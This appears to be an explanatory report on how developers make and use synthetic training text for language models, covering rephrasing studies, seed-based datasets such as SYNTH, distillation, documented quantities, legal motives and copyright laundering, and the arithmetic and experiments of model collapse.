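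#### What the systematic studies found

Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens to find out which choices matter when making synthetic text. In most of their experiments, they trained a student model with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half original web text. They averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Students this small score low, so the differences between their scores matter more than the scores themselves. A student trained only on DCLM, a carefully filtered web dataset, scored 13.8.

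The prompt made a large difference. Maths problems brought the score to 15.3, tables to 14.8, Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer pairs to 14.6 and tutorials to 14.3. Wikipedia-style paraphrases (13.1) and summaries (13.0) did worse than DCLM. Reorganising a page helped more than rewording it. Part of the gain may come from the benchmarks, which consist largely of questions, and Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the test. Their structured formats did much better than ordinary web text on reading comprehension but worse on two tests of everyday common sense.

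The size of the generator mattered much less. Maini and colleagues had Llama models of three sizes rephrase the same web text. Models trained on the rephrased text scored 47.3 percent on average with a 1-billion-parameter generator, 48.8 percent with 3 billion and 49.2 percent with 8 billion, compared with 45.5 percent without synthetic text. Going beyond about 3 billion parameters added little. In the FinePhrase experiments, the gains stopped at about 1 billion. The score rose from 13.8 with 270 million parameters to 15.3 with 1 billion, but was 14.8 with 27 billion. Repeating a run with different random settings moved scores by up to half a point, so this slight drop is weak evidence that large generators do harm. Difficult prompts need a somewhat larger generator. REWIRE's prompt, which makes the generator plan before it writes, worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

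Tramel attributes the plateau to the generator's task of reformatting knowledge that the page already contains, which is easier than reasoning. Maini and colleagues compared generators from four model families, and their results also fit this explanation. The scores of the models trained on the generators' text differed by only one percentage point, and the generator that was weakest on benchmarks produced the best training text.

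Niklaus and colleagues found a wider gap between model families. Models trained on text from Hugging Face's SmolLM2 performed better than those trained on text from Alibaba's Qwen 3, although both generators had 1.7 billion parameters. In a sample of 1,000 maths problems, Qwen 3 always followed the requested format, whereas SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68 percent of the time. But 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs opened with the same word, while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call this uniformity "template collapse" and conclude that variety matters more than tidy formatting. The evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation between rigid formatting and the trained models' performance was just −0.29, and SmolLM2 had already been trained on rewriting, which could also explain its advantage.

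The choice of source pages also affected the score. A student trained only on FineWeb's best pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of that text with rewritten versions of FineWeb's worst pages raised the score to 13.0, and using rewritten versions of the best pages instead raised it to 14.3. Rephrasing can therefore recover pages that a quality filter would discard, though in the generator's words instead of the original writers'.

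Mixing in human-written text helped in some cases. Models trained on synthetic tutorials alone scored 12.3, while those trained on an equal mix of tutorials and web text scored 14.3. With maths problems in place of tutorials, the difference was negligible. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent, every mixture beat DCLM, and the best results came at 60 to 80 percent. Maini and colleagues report that a single format stops helping in long training runs, while models trained on BeyondWeb's varied formats kept improving. DatologyAI, which made BeyondWeb, sells data curation, so it has an interest in that comparison.

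Both studies measured the student models' skills but not their opinions, so the finding that the choice of generator has little effect on benchmark scores cannot be extended to those opinions.

### Writing from a small set of seeds

A developer can also give the generator a topic or a short passage and have it write something new. Mistral's Mixtral model wrote the textbooks, blog posts and stories in Cosmopedia, an open dataset of about 27 billion tokens. People supplied the topics and some web extracts, but most of the content came from what the model had learned in training, so its errors and preferences can enter the text more easily than in rephrasing. Writing new text brought little benefit in experiments by Maini and colleagues, where plain summaries of web pages worked nearly as well as Cosmopedia.

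SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens from the French company Pleias, ties the generator more closely to its seeds. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the pipeline, which uses 58,698 Wikipedia articles as seeds. About 50,000 come from Wikipedia editors' list of "vital articles", and Pleias added 8,698 on law, medicine and chemistry after early models showed gaps in those subjects. Pleias also used 3,727 Wikibooks pages, mostly on cooking and practical matters, and 130 documents on subjects such as recent events and the models themselves.

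Pleias then trained two helper models on the output of a frontier model, one of the most capable then available. One helper writes questions and the other answers them. The question-writer is an adapted version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Pleias had tried prompting a single large model with varying instructions, but the questions were too similar in phrasing and format.

To make the dataset, a program goes through every seed passage 100 times. Before each question, it picks six properties at random, using fixed probabilities: the type of question, its difficulty, the imagined user, the language, the style and the kind of result. For 20 percent of questions, the result has to be a refusal, a correction or a hedge, which affects how readily the trained model abstains. The question-writer then writes a question with these properties. The answering model receives the question, the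 seed passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the seeds. It writes an answer and a reasoning trace (the intermediate steps) in a shorthand with symbols for certain and uncertain claims.

Other pipelines add exercises in arithmetic, creative writing, translation, editing and answering questions from retrieved documents. The arithmetic pipeline starts from about 3,000 templates, changes the numbers and recalculates the solutions. In total, the pipelines turned about 80 million tokens of seed passages into roughly a thousand times as much text.

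The facts in SYNTH come mostly from Wikipedia's contributors. Wikipedia's editors ranked the topics, and Pleias chose the six properties and their probabilities. Models wrote nearly all the sentences, having learned to do so from another model. About a fifth of the text is in languages other than English, but the reasoning traces are always in English. *It's All Training* acknowledges that the seeds reflect the interests of English-speaking Wikipedia contributors.

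Pleias trained models on SYNTH alone, without a separate post-training stage. A 600-million-parameter model beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after those models had post-training. It did poorly on tests that depend on broad knowledge of the web. The largest SYNTH model has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a frontier model.

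Some seed sets concern values directly. Two of the synthetic datasets that NVIDIA (2026) lists for its model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning start from Moral Stories and Social Chemistry, collections of everyday moral norms and situations that crowdworkers wrote. Mixtral and Qwen models expanded these into about 342 million tokens, less than 0.002 percent of the more than 20 trillion tokens in Nemotron's pretraining.

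### Reasoning traces and self-training

Few people write down every step of their thinking, so the web contains little text that shows a long chain of reasoning. Developers obtain such text by distillation, in which they give a strong model a problem and store both its answer and the steps that led to it. NVIDIA, for example, took human-written competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produce 40 billion tokens of synthetic text from them. A model can also write the problem. In a method Tramel describes, one model reads a passage on chemistry and writes an exam question inspired by it, and a model that hasn't seen the passage then reasons its way to an answer. People still supply the passage or the problem, and sometimes the correct solution, but models write all of the reasoning.

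NVIDIA filters this output by checking code with compilers, running numerical checks, and removing traces that repeat themselves. But a correct final answer is weak evidence about the quality of the rest of the trace. NVIDIA's audits found that some of the generator models occasionally sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The company now deletes traces that match certain keywords and text patterns. This filter catches slants that somebody has already noticed and can express as a pattern, but it is likely to miss a slant that shows only in what a trace leaves out.

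In self-training, the model under development or its direct predecessor generates the training text. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and the developer trains the model on those that pass. Reinforcement learning uses the same marks, but without first collecting the successful attempts as training text. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains used reinforcement learning to train its coding model on mathematics and on programs that a computer can run and test.

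A model's output can be checked without having the answer in advance. If a model translates a Python program into C++, a computer can run both versions and compare the results. Microsoft's developers used a related method for their model Phi-4. According to Tramel, they had a model work out which problem existing code solves, and kept the pairs in which the problem and code matched.

In these methods, people supply the problems and the checker's rules, and the model writes every solution. This works for code and mathematics because a computer can check whether an answer is right. No program can do this for an essay on immigration, so developers who want to filter such essays have to rely on human raters or another model's judgement.

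### Documented quantities

The largest documented effort was for Trinity Large, an open model from the US company Arcee. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it. About 6.5 trillion were English web text rephrased with methods that extend BeyondWeb, 1 trillion were in other languages and 0.8 trillion were code. The training mix contained 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. The report doesn't give the synthetic share, but we can infer that it was about 40 percent (8 of 20 trillion) if all the generated text entered the mix exactly once.

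NVIDIA publishes more detail about Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, but its figures are hard to turn into a percentage. It names the seed data and generator models for dozens of synthetic pretraining datasets. Those with a stated size add up to more than 1.6 trillion tokens, but the size of many others is "undisclosed". The "synthetic" label also covers very different kinds of text, including 390 billion tokens of translated web text and 428 billion tokens of web pages about code from which Microsoft's phi-4 extracted the content while preserving its structure. A page that a model has only cleaned up keeps far more of what its author wrote than a maths problem that a model has made from it.

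The available figures for Kimi and Qwen, two leading Chinese model families, are vaguer. Maini and colleagues list both among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or clear gains from it. Tramel says Alibaba used "trillions" of synthetic tokens for Qwen3. Tramel also cites an experiment by Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, in which rephrasing a text ten times and training once on each version worked at least as well as rephrasing it once and training on the result ten times.

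| Model or dataset | Synthetic tokens | All training tokens | Synthetic share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | 1.9 trillion | 6.3 trillion | 30 percent, by division | Tramel |
| Phi-4 (2024) | about 400 billion | about 10 trillion | about 40 percent, as reported | Tramel, except for the total |
| Qwen3 (2025) | "trillions" | about 36 trillion | not stated | Tramel; *It's All Training* |
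| Trinity Large (2026) | over 8 trillion generated | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | about 40 percent, inferred | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (2026) | over 1.6 trillion with stated sizes | over 20 trillion | not stated | NVIDIA |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | not stated | 10.6 trillion | not stated | Kojic and colleagues |
| A.X K2 (2026) | not stated | 8.2 trillion in pretraining | not stated | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |

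The synthetic share in the Phi-4 row depends on whether repetitions are counted. The 400 billion synthetic tokens equal only 4 percent of 10 trillion, but Microsoft repeated them many times during training, so they made up about 40 percent of the text used to train the model.

A developer can also train on synthetic text that another company generated. SK Telecom built A.X K2 under a Korean government programme meant to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems. Yet the largest part of the model's English web text comes from a newer version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset, which includes pages that models rewrote or translated. NVIDIA says it used Alibaba's Qwen3 and a Mistral model to rewrite Common Crawl pages. A.X K2 therefore probably learned some of its English from Chinese and French models, although SK Telecom trained it from scratch and may never have prompted either of them for this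 text.

The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI has said that synthetic data was important to GPT-5, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish what share of their training text is synthetic, or a full account of the seeds, prompts, generators and filters used to make it. The documented figures come mainly from developers of open models, whose practices may differ. Industry-wide percentages, such as those from the consultancy Gartner, are forecasts, so they do not show how much synthetic text these laboratories use.

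## How far legal limits explain the move to synthetic text

Developers began generating trillions of synthetic tokens in the same years that publishers sued them and blocked their crawlers. The timing is consistent with legal limits causing the shift, but also with other explanations. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what else developers can do when a source closes, and whether they would have reason to generate text even if every source stayed open.

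### The alternatives when a source closes

A developer that loses access to a source has at least five options. The costs below are rough estimates, and the book costs assume 100,000 words per book.

| Option | Approximate cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| License the source | Over $37 billion per trillion tokens for books at HarperCollins's rate, far less for web pages | Owners can refuse |
| Buy and scan printed books | Perhaps $75 million per trillion tokens | The supply of books, and a legal position that rests on one trial judge's ruling |
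| Train on customers' data | Little money | Privacy law, contracts and customers who opt out |
| Repeat text already held | Computing time | Little benefit after about four passes |
| Generate synthetic text | Under $100,000 per trillion tokens for simple rephrasing | Rephrasing adds few new facts |

Anthropic tried to license books before buying them. It hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, and he approached major publishers about licences for large collections. According to Le360's *Project Panama*, those talks "withered", and Anthropic turned to distributors and second-hand dealers.

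Anthropic called the resulting programme Project Panama. Workers cut the spines off books so that the pages could go through fast scanners, then discarded the paper. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's finding that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year. Those totals are consistent with an average of about $10 a book, which is the basis for the $75 million in the table. Anthropic also had a non-legal reason to want books. Documents quoted in Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) show that its executives wanted Claude to learn "how to write well" instead of imitating "low quality internet speak".

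Amazon does the same thing. In August 2026, 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reported that an anonymous customer's order of about 1,000 books from one seller went to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. The reporters had hidden an Apple tracking tag in one of the books (quoted in Willison, 2026). Warehouse employees said that all they do is receive printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Amazon told City AM that it buys books to develop and improve its products and services (*Amazon says it buys books in bulk to ‘improve products’*).

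Bulk buying of this kind is evidence against the simple account that legal limits drive developers away from human writing. Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* favoured training on purchased books, and the $1.5 billion settlement showed how much pirated ones could cost. A developer responding to both would buy more human-written text. However, the ruling and settlement may not have prompted the purchases. Anthropic started Project Panama in early 2024, more than a year before Alsup ruled, and Amazon has not said when or why it began.

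Other buyers may be doing the same. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a company called 2077AI asked an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem to quote for 3,001 titles, mostly recent academic books, with shipping to China. The company did not answer questions about why it wanted them.

Scanning books can improve a training set, but it probably cannot replace the web. The researcher Niklas Muennighoff told Communications of the ACM that he estimates books account for about 1.8 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Olmo 3 used more than three times that many tokens in pretraining.

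Far more text is privately held. *Synthetic Data as a Deal Asset* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown for companies that buy AI businesses, quotes Ari Morcos of DatologyAI as saying that most of the world's data is proprietary and "sitting on company servers". AI companies can get some of this text through their own products. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began training on conversations with Claude from consumers who did not opt out. Business contracts usually prohibit such training, and European privacy law restricts it. Chat logs are also a poor substitute for human writing because the model writes much of each conversation.

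A developer can also train on the same text several times. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a 2023 study found that up to four passes work almost as well as fresh text, but the gains shrink quickly after that. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that the value of further passes falls towards zero and that training eventually makes the model worse at predicting text it has not seen. This is overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. A larger model does not solve the problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, in experiments with only 200 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

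Rephrasing partly avoids this limit because it repeats a page's content in new words, as in Moonshot's experiment with ten versions of the same text. Even a developer with permission to use every page on the web would therefore have a reason to reword the best ones.

### Scarcity, quality and missing reasoning

The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they later updated with figures for 2024, started from the size of Google's index:

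tokens on the indexed web ≈ number of pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

The researchers' central values were 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and a quarter of a token per byte, which multiply to about 440 trillion tokens. All three numbers are uncertain, so they ran a simulation over the plausible range of each, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted for quality and repetition, judging that only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on and that repeating this text in training could make it worth up to five times its size. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the work, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

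The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues proposed synthetic text as one way to continue after that.

The models with published figures have not reached this point. Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens, including synthetic text, which is roughly an eighth of Epoch's central estimate. But developers can run short of good text long before they exhaust the total supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs.

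Epoch's growth rate also gives a sense of how much the legal limits add to a general shortage. If owners withdraw a share s of the stock while demand keeps growing 2.4-fold each year, developers reach the end of it sooner by

t = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln 2.4

years. The Data Provenance Initiative found about 5 percent of the tokens in C4 under a full restriction. Losing 5 percent of the stock would bring the date forward by about three weeks, and losing a third would bring it forward by less than six months. This calculation treats all tokens as equal, whereas the sites that block crawlers include many of the best sources. Legal limits can therefore cause a shortage of good journalism without much affecting the total supply of text.

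Developers also have a commercial reason to improve text they already hold. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small-scale experiments that compared advances in model design with advances in data. The oldest dataset, from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the newest, a trained classifier chose pages from far more of the web. On what the article calls a "naive interpretation", better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the progress researchers credit to better algorithms may come from better data. Both articles concern data quality in general, and the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments used filtered human-written text, but the articles help to explain why a company would pay to reword pages it could use as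 they are.

Reasoning traces are a different case because most human reasoning was never written down. *It's All Training* gives this as a reason leading laboratories use strong models to build their own datasets. Laboratories can instead pay experts to write out their work. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Such work is expensive, and a ruling that all training is fair use would not make it cheaper.

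Rephrasing is also a poor way to replace a closed source, because a developer that cannot get a newspaper's archive cannot rephrase it. Most of the synthetic text made for Trinity Large is rephrased English web pages, so at most the legal limits gave its developer, Arcee, a reason to get more out of the pages it could still use.

### Evidence for a legal motive

The Pleias researchers make the most direct statement that the law did play a part. They write in *It's All Training* that some site owners took countermeasures against AI scraping and that, as a result, "most labs have diversified their training mix". They know the field well, since Pleias builds training datasets, but they quote no laboratory that gives this reason for its own choices. Their examples of the new material also include digitised cultural heritage and scientific literature, so even on their account, closed websites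 led developers partly to other human writing.

The law firm Mayer Brown writes that synthetic text partly relieves the shortage of public data and avoids some licensing costs and exposure to lawsuits. This is a plausible view from lawyers who advise on such deals, but it does not show whether the shortage or the licensing and legal concerns matter more.

Copyright could also lead developers to rephrase pages they already have, because a model trained only on paraphrases is less likely to repeat the originals word for word. The New York Times's suit and the German case over song lyrics both concern this kind of repetition. The Pleias researchers mention that verbatim copying is off-limits for copyright reasons, but the researchers who ran the large rephrasing experiments justify their methods mainly by benchmark scores.

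The history of Microsoft's Phi models does not fit the legal explanation well. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 mostly on synthetic textbooks and released it in September 2023, the month the Authors Guild sued OpenAI, so the work must have begun before most of the lawsuits. According to *It's All Training*, Microsoft brought back selected web text in later versions because textbooks written to a single pattern had too little variety. It did so while the lawsuits were multiplying.

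Developers in countries with looser copyright rules also use synthetic text. Japanese law has allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial training, since 2019, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Researchers in Tokyo nevertheless used a Llama model to rewrite about 16 billion tokens of computer code and 2 billion of mathematics, and reported that training on the rewritten versions gave better results than training on the originals. China has no equally clear exception, but its developers have faced far fewer copyright suits than American developers. Alibaba used trillions of synthetic tokens for Qwen3, and Moonshot rephrased text for Kimi K2.

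This comparison is crude. Alibaba has not published its synthetic share, so it cannot be compared with the roughly 40 percent inferred for Trinity Large. Blocks on crawlers also apply wherever the operator is based, and companies that sell models in Europe or the United States have to consider the law there. Still, developers under lighter legal pressure use a great deal of synthetic text, which would be surprising if copyright were the main cause of the move to it.

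Legal limits therefore seem to be a real but secondary reason for the move to synthetic text. Developers made most of the documented synthetic text to improve model performance. Copyright better explains their licences and some of their book purchases. The balance of motives could be different at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish too little about their training text for outsiders to judge.

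### Whether rewriting cures the copying

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* gives developers reason to doubt that generating text frees them from the original owner's rights, which they might hope for even if they generate it for other reasons. Ross trained its search engine on memos, not on the headnotes. According to the 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, LegalEase gave the lawyers who wrote those memos a guide on how to turn headnotes into questions and told them not to just copy and paste. Judge Bibas nevertheless found that many of the questions copied the headnotes.

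As Montgomery-Reeves notes, Ross did not dispute on appeal to the Third Circuit that LegalEase had copied headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for the copying. The finding that the reworded questions were copies therefore rests on Bibas's ruling, which other judges need not follow.

When a developer has a machine rephrase a page, the page can be copied twice. The developer makes the first copy by putting the page into the generator's prompt, regardless of the output. The output may be a second copy if it keeps the author's expression, such as distinctive phrasing or the arrangement of points. Copyright does not cover facts, so in the earlier example of the closed library, the answer that gives the date and the savings would probably be safe, but a close paraphrase of the parent's whole complaint might not be. Quality checks can increase this risk. Yu and Xiong, for instance, rewarded their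 generator for staying close to the source in meaning and structure, and a copyright owner would look for the same similarities.

Ross lost, however, because its copying was not fair use, and a chatbot's developer may have a better defence. If a court accepts that training on a novel is fair use, training on a paraphrase of it should be at least as easy to defend. If the court rejects that defence, *Ross* suggests that a close paraphrase will not protect the developer. Rewriting helps most when the generator takes the facts from a text but not its expression.

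The legal risk is less clear when one company rewrites the text and another trains on it. Ross had commissioned its memos, while SK Telecom used a public dataset that NVIDIA had already made. Mayer Brown wrote in July 2026 that courts had not yet resolved how infringement risk applies to synthetic datasets. The firm advises buyers to find out which model generated the text and what that model was trained on.

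### Copyright laundering

Copyright owners may be unable to prove infringement after several rounds of synthetic text generation. In a US copyright suit, the owner has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, give a hypothetical example of what they call copyright laundering. A developer trains a model on copyrighted books, filters the obvious copies out of its output and trains a second model on what remains. The developer then trains a third model on the second model's output. A novelist whose book was used to train the first model has no similar passage to show a court, and little chance of tracing her book through the chain.

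Their remedy adapts a rule of US criminal procedure called "the fruit of the poisonous tree", under which courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. It would work as follows:

1. A court finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, either because it obtained the works illegally or because the use was not fair.
2. A copyright owner shows that a later model derives principally from that one. The later model may have started from the same parameters, for example, or a material part of its training text may be the earlier model's output.
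3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
4. The developer can produce records that show an independent and lawful training history. Alternatively, it can retrain the model on clean text or remove the earlier model's influence, and let independent auditors check the result.
5. If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy in proportion to the harm. It could order royalties, block part of the model, or bar its use for as long as lawful development would have taken. Destruction would be reserved for exceptional cases.

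The main argument for shifting the burden of proof is that only the developer has the records. US patent law already shifts the burden in a similar way when a patent owner cannot find out how a rival makes its product.

Critics could object that the rule would deter useful research, especially by small companies that cannot afford to document everything. Mukherjee and Chang reply that developers would turn to lawful sources, much as licensed streaming grew after the courts stopped the file-sharing service Napster. They also stress that whether the first model was unlawful would still depend on fair use.

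The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict rule of this kind in intellectual property law could penalise valuable products that do not themselves infringe. He thinks courts should consider the infringer's state of mind, the chance of detection and how much the final product adds. Mukherjee and Chang answer that nobody can assess these factors when many automated steps separate the first model from the last. This is less convincing when a company deliberately trains on one rival's output, since its intentions may be easy to establish.

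A more basic objection is that copyright protects expression, not influence. If the third model never produces anything similar to the novel, the chain may have removed the protected expression rather than hidden it. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the test in copyright law is generally whether the end product infringes, but they think a developer should not profit from an unlawful act merely because it added more steps. The dispute is therefore partly about whether copyright should cover the benefits of copying as well as the copies themselves.

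The proposal would also have little to apply to at present. Mukherjee and Chang offer *Ross* as a model case for the first step, but Ross's system only returned existing passages, so it could not have written training text for a successor. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for the developers on training itself, and the piracy claims against Anthropic ended in a settlement. Because the rule depends on a court's finding, it would also give developers another reason to settle before a judge rules.

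### Output terms and the choice of generator

AI companies place their own limits on synthetic text. Mayer Brown points out that the terms of many proprietary models restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are examples. These restrictions depend on contract, because US copyright does not protect text without enough human authorship. A company can close a customer's account or sue for breach, but it has a much weaker claim against someone who finds the same output on a public web page.

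Such terms are part of the dispute between the United States and China over distillation. The six Chinese companies that US security agencies accused in September 2026 include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). The agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the disagreement is largely about permission and methods of access. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the accusations are right, contract terms did little to stop these companies from using the output of US models.

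The terms probably have more effect on developers that publish their datasets. Anyone can see which generator they used, so they have good reason to choose a model whose licence lets them train on its output. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, and Alibaba and Mistral have released many models under similarly permissive terms. Models from these three companies recur in the documented datasets. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral models, Cosmopedia was generated with Mistral's Mixtral, and Pleias used Qwen 3 for the arithmetic in SYNTH.

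This pattern suggests some concentration, but licence terms are only one possible cause. For a developer that needs trillions of tokens, running a small open model on its own chips is usually cheaper than paying for each answer from a proprietary one, and small models are good enough for most rephrasing. The terms also do not exclude proprietary models altogether, since Olmo 3's mid-training text includes reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The largest laboratories can avoid other companies' terms by generating text with their own models.

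Shared datasets may do more than the terms do to concentrate text generation in a few models. Rewriting trillions of tokens is expensive enough that many developers instead download a finished dataset, as SK Telecom did with NVIDIA's, and so accept its maker's choice of generator.

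## How training on model output loses rare text

Every training set is a sample of what people have written and can miss rare things by chance. If a model learns from such a sample and then writes the training text for another model, the second model is unlikely to learn what the sample missed. Over many rounds, these losses can add up to model collapse, and quality can fall as well. Whether this happens depends mainly on how much human-written text stays in the mix and which model output developers select.

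### The arithmetic of a rare view

Suppose people express some view in a share p of all texts on a subject, and a developer draws n of those texts at random. Each text lacks the view with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n lack it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A view found in one text in a thousand (p = 0.001) would be missing from about 37 percent of samples of 1,000 texts (n = 1,000). A view ten times as common would be missing from only about one such sample in 23,000, and a view ten times rarer would be missing from 90 percent of them. Here n is the number of texts on the subject, so for a local dispute or a small language it may be low even if the whole training set holds billions of documents.

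Now let a chain of models learn from one another, and assume for simplicity that each model expresses the view exactly as often as its training text did. A share a of each generation's training text is human-written and always contains the view at its original rate p. The rest consists of n texts by the previous model. If k of those n texts contain the view, the next model's rate is

f = a·p + (1 − a)·k/n

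Averaged over many such chains, the rate stays at p, because sampling errors go in both directions. But the rate in any single chain wanders. Each round adds sampling noise, and the human-written share pulls the rate back towards p. The two effects balance when the variance of the rate reaches

V = [(1 − a)²·p(1 − p)/n] / [1 − (1 − a)²(1 − 1/n)]

Take a view found in 1 percent of texts, with n = 1,000 and a human-written share of 10 percent. The top of the fraction is about 0.000008 and the bottom about 0.19, so V is about 0.000042. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.65 percentage points. Models in this chain will often express the view in anything from about 0.4 to 1.6 percent of their texts. They cannot go below 0.1 percent, because the human-written part alone supplies that much. Other shares give these results:

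| Human-written share | Standard deviation of the rate | Lowest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.18 points | 0.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.65 points | 0.1 percent |
| 1 percent | 2.2 points | 0.01 percent |
| None | 10 points | 0 |

Without human-written text, nothing pulls the rate back toward 1 percent. Once a generation's sample contains either no examples of the view or nothing else, every later sample will be the same, because each model learns only from the previous model's output. Every chain eventually reaches one of these two outcomes. Because the average rate across chains stays at 1 percent, the view becomes universal in 1 percent of chains and is lost in the other 99 percent. With n = 1,000, a chain takes about 110 generations on average to reach either outcome, according to a standard approximation from population genetics, where the same equations describe how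 a gene variant spreads or dies out by chance.

Unlike the model in this calculation, which only counts, a neural network gives every possible sentence some probability. It can therefore produce a view that was absent from its training data, and it can also merge two views into one. The calculation leaves out these effects and covers only the loss caused by the finite size of the sample.

### The founding experiment

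The problem became widely known in 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they fine-tuned the next generation of the model on this dataset. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

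The researchers scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the original model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. When they added a random 10 percent of it to every generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

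A larger share of the later models' output was text to which the original model would have given a high probability, but some was so odd that the original model would never have produced it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about churches, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Much of the later output was repetitive, so the researchers tried penalising repetition, but this roughly doubled the perplexity.

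Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. The first is sampling error, calculated above, which shrinks as samples grow. The other two can persist even with unlimited text. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best version of the network. These errors can compound over generations.

The design probably made collapse more severe than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so rare wording was less likely to appear in every round. They also fine-tuned one small model on a small dataset, because repeating a full pretraining run many times would have cost too much. The worst results came when they kept no human-written text, which no large developer is known to do.

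### Replacing human text or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when synthetic text is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. They pretrained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset the same size as TinyStories. In one series, the next model trained only on this new dataset, while in the other it trained on the original stories plus everything earlier models had written.

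The models became steadily worse at predicting real stories with replacement, but stayed as good or improved slightly with accumulation. The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the researchers ran another series in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only synthetic text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories matters as well as the amount of data.

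The researchers then proved a version of this result for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let g be the number of generations, T the number of data points that each generation adds, d the number of input variables and σ² the amount of noise. The average error on new data is

with replacement: g · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

with accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

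With accumulation, the newest batch in generation g makes up 1/g of the data, so its noise moves the fitted line by 1/g as much. Because the error is squared, the batch adds 1/g² of the starting error. These additions shrink fast enough that the total error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value. After ten generations, the error is 10 times its starting value with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. The bound holds even though the human-written share of the data falls towards zero. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

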